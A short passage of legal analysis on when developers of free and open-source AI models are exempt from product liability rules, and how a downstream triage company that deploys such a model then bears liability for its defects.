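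Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. The universities behind Apertus would probably qualify. A company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service might not, because supply can be commercial even when it is free of charge. A licence that restricts how people may use or change the model could also rule out the exemption.

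If the exemption applies, the triage company is liable for defects in the model and cannot use the directive to share the cost with the developer. The company then has the strongest reason to want a certificate, and the developer has little legal reason to pay for one.
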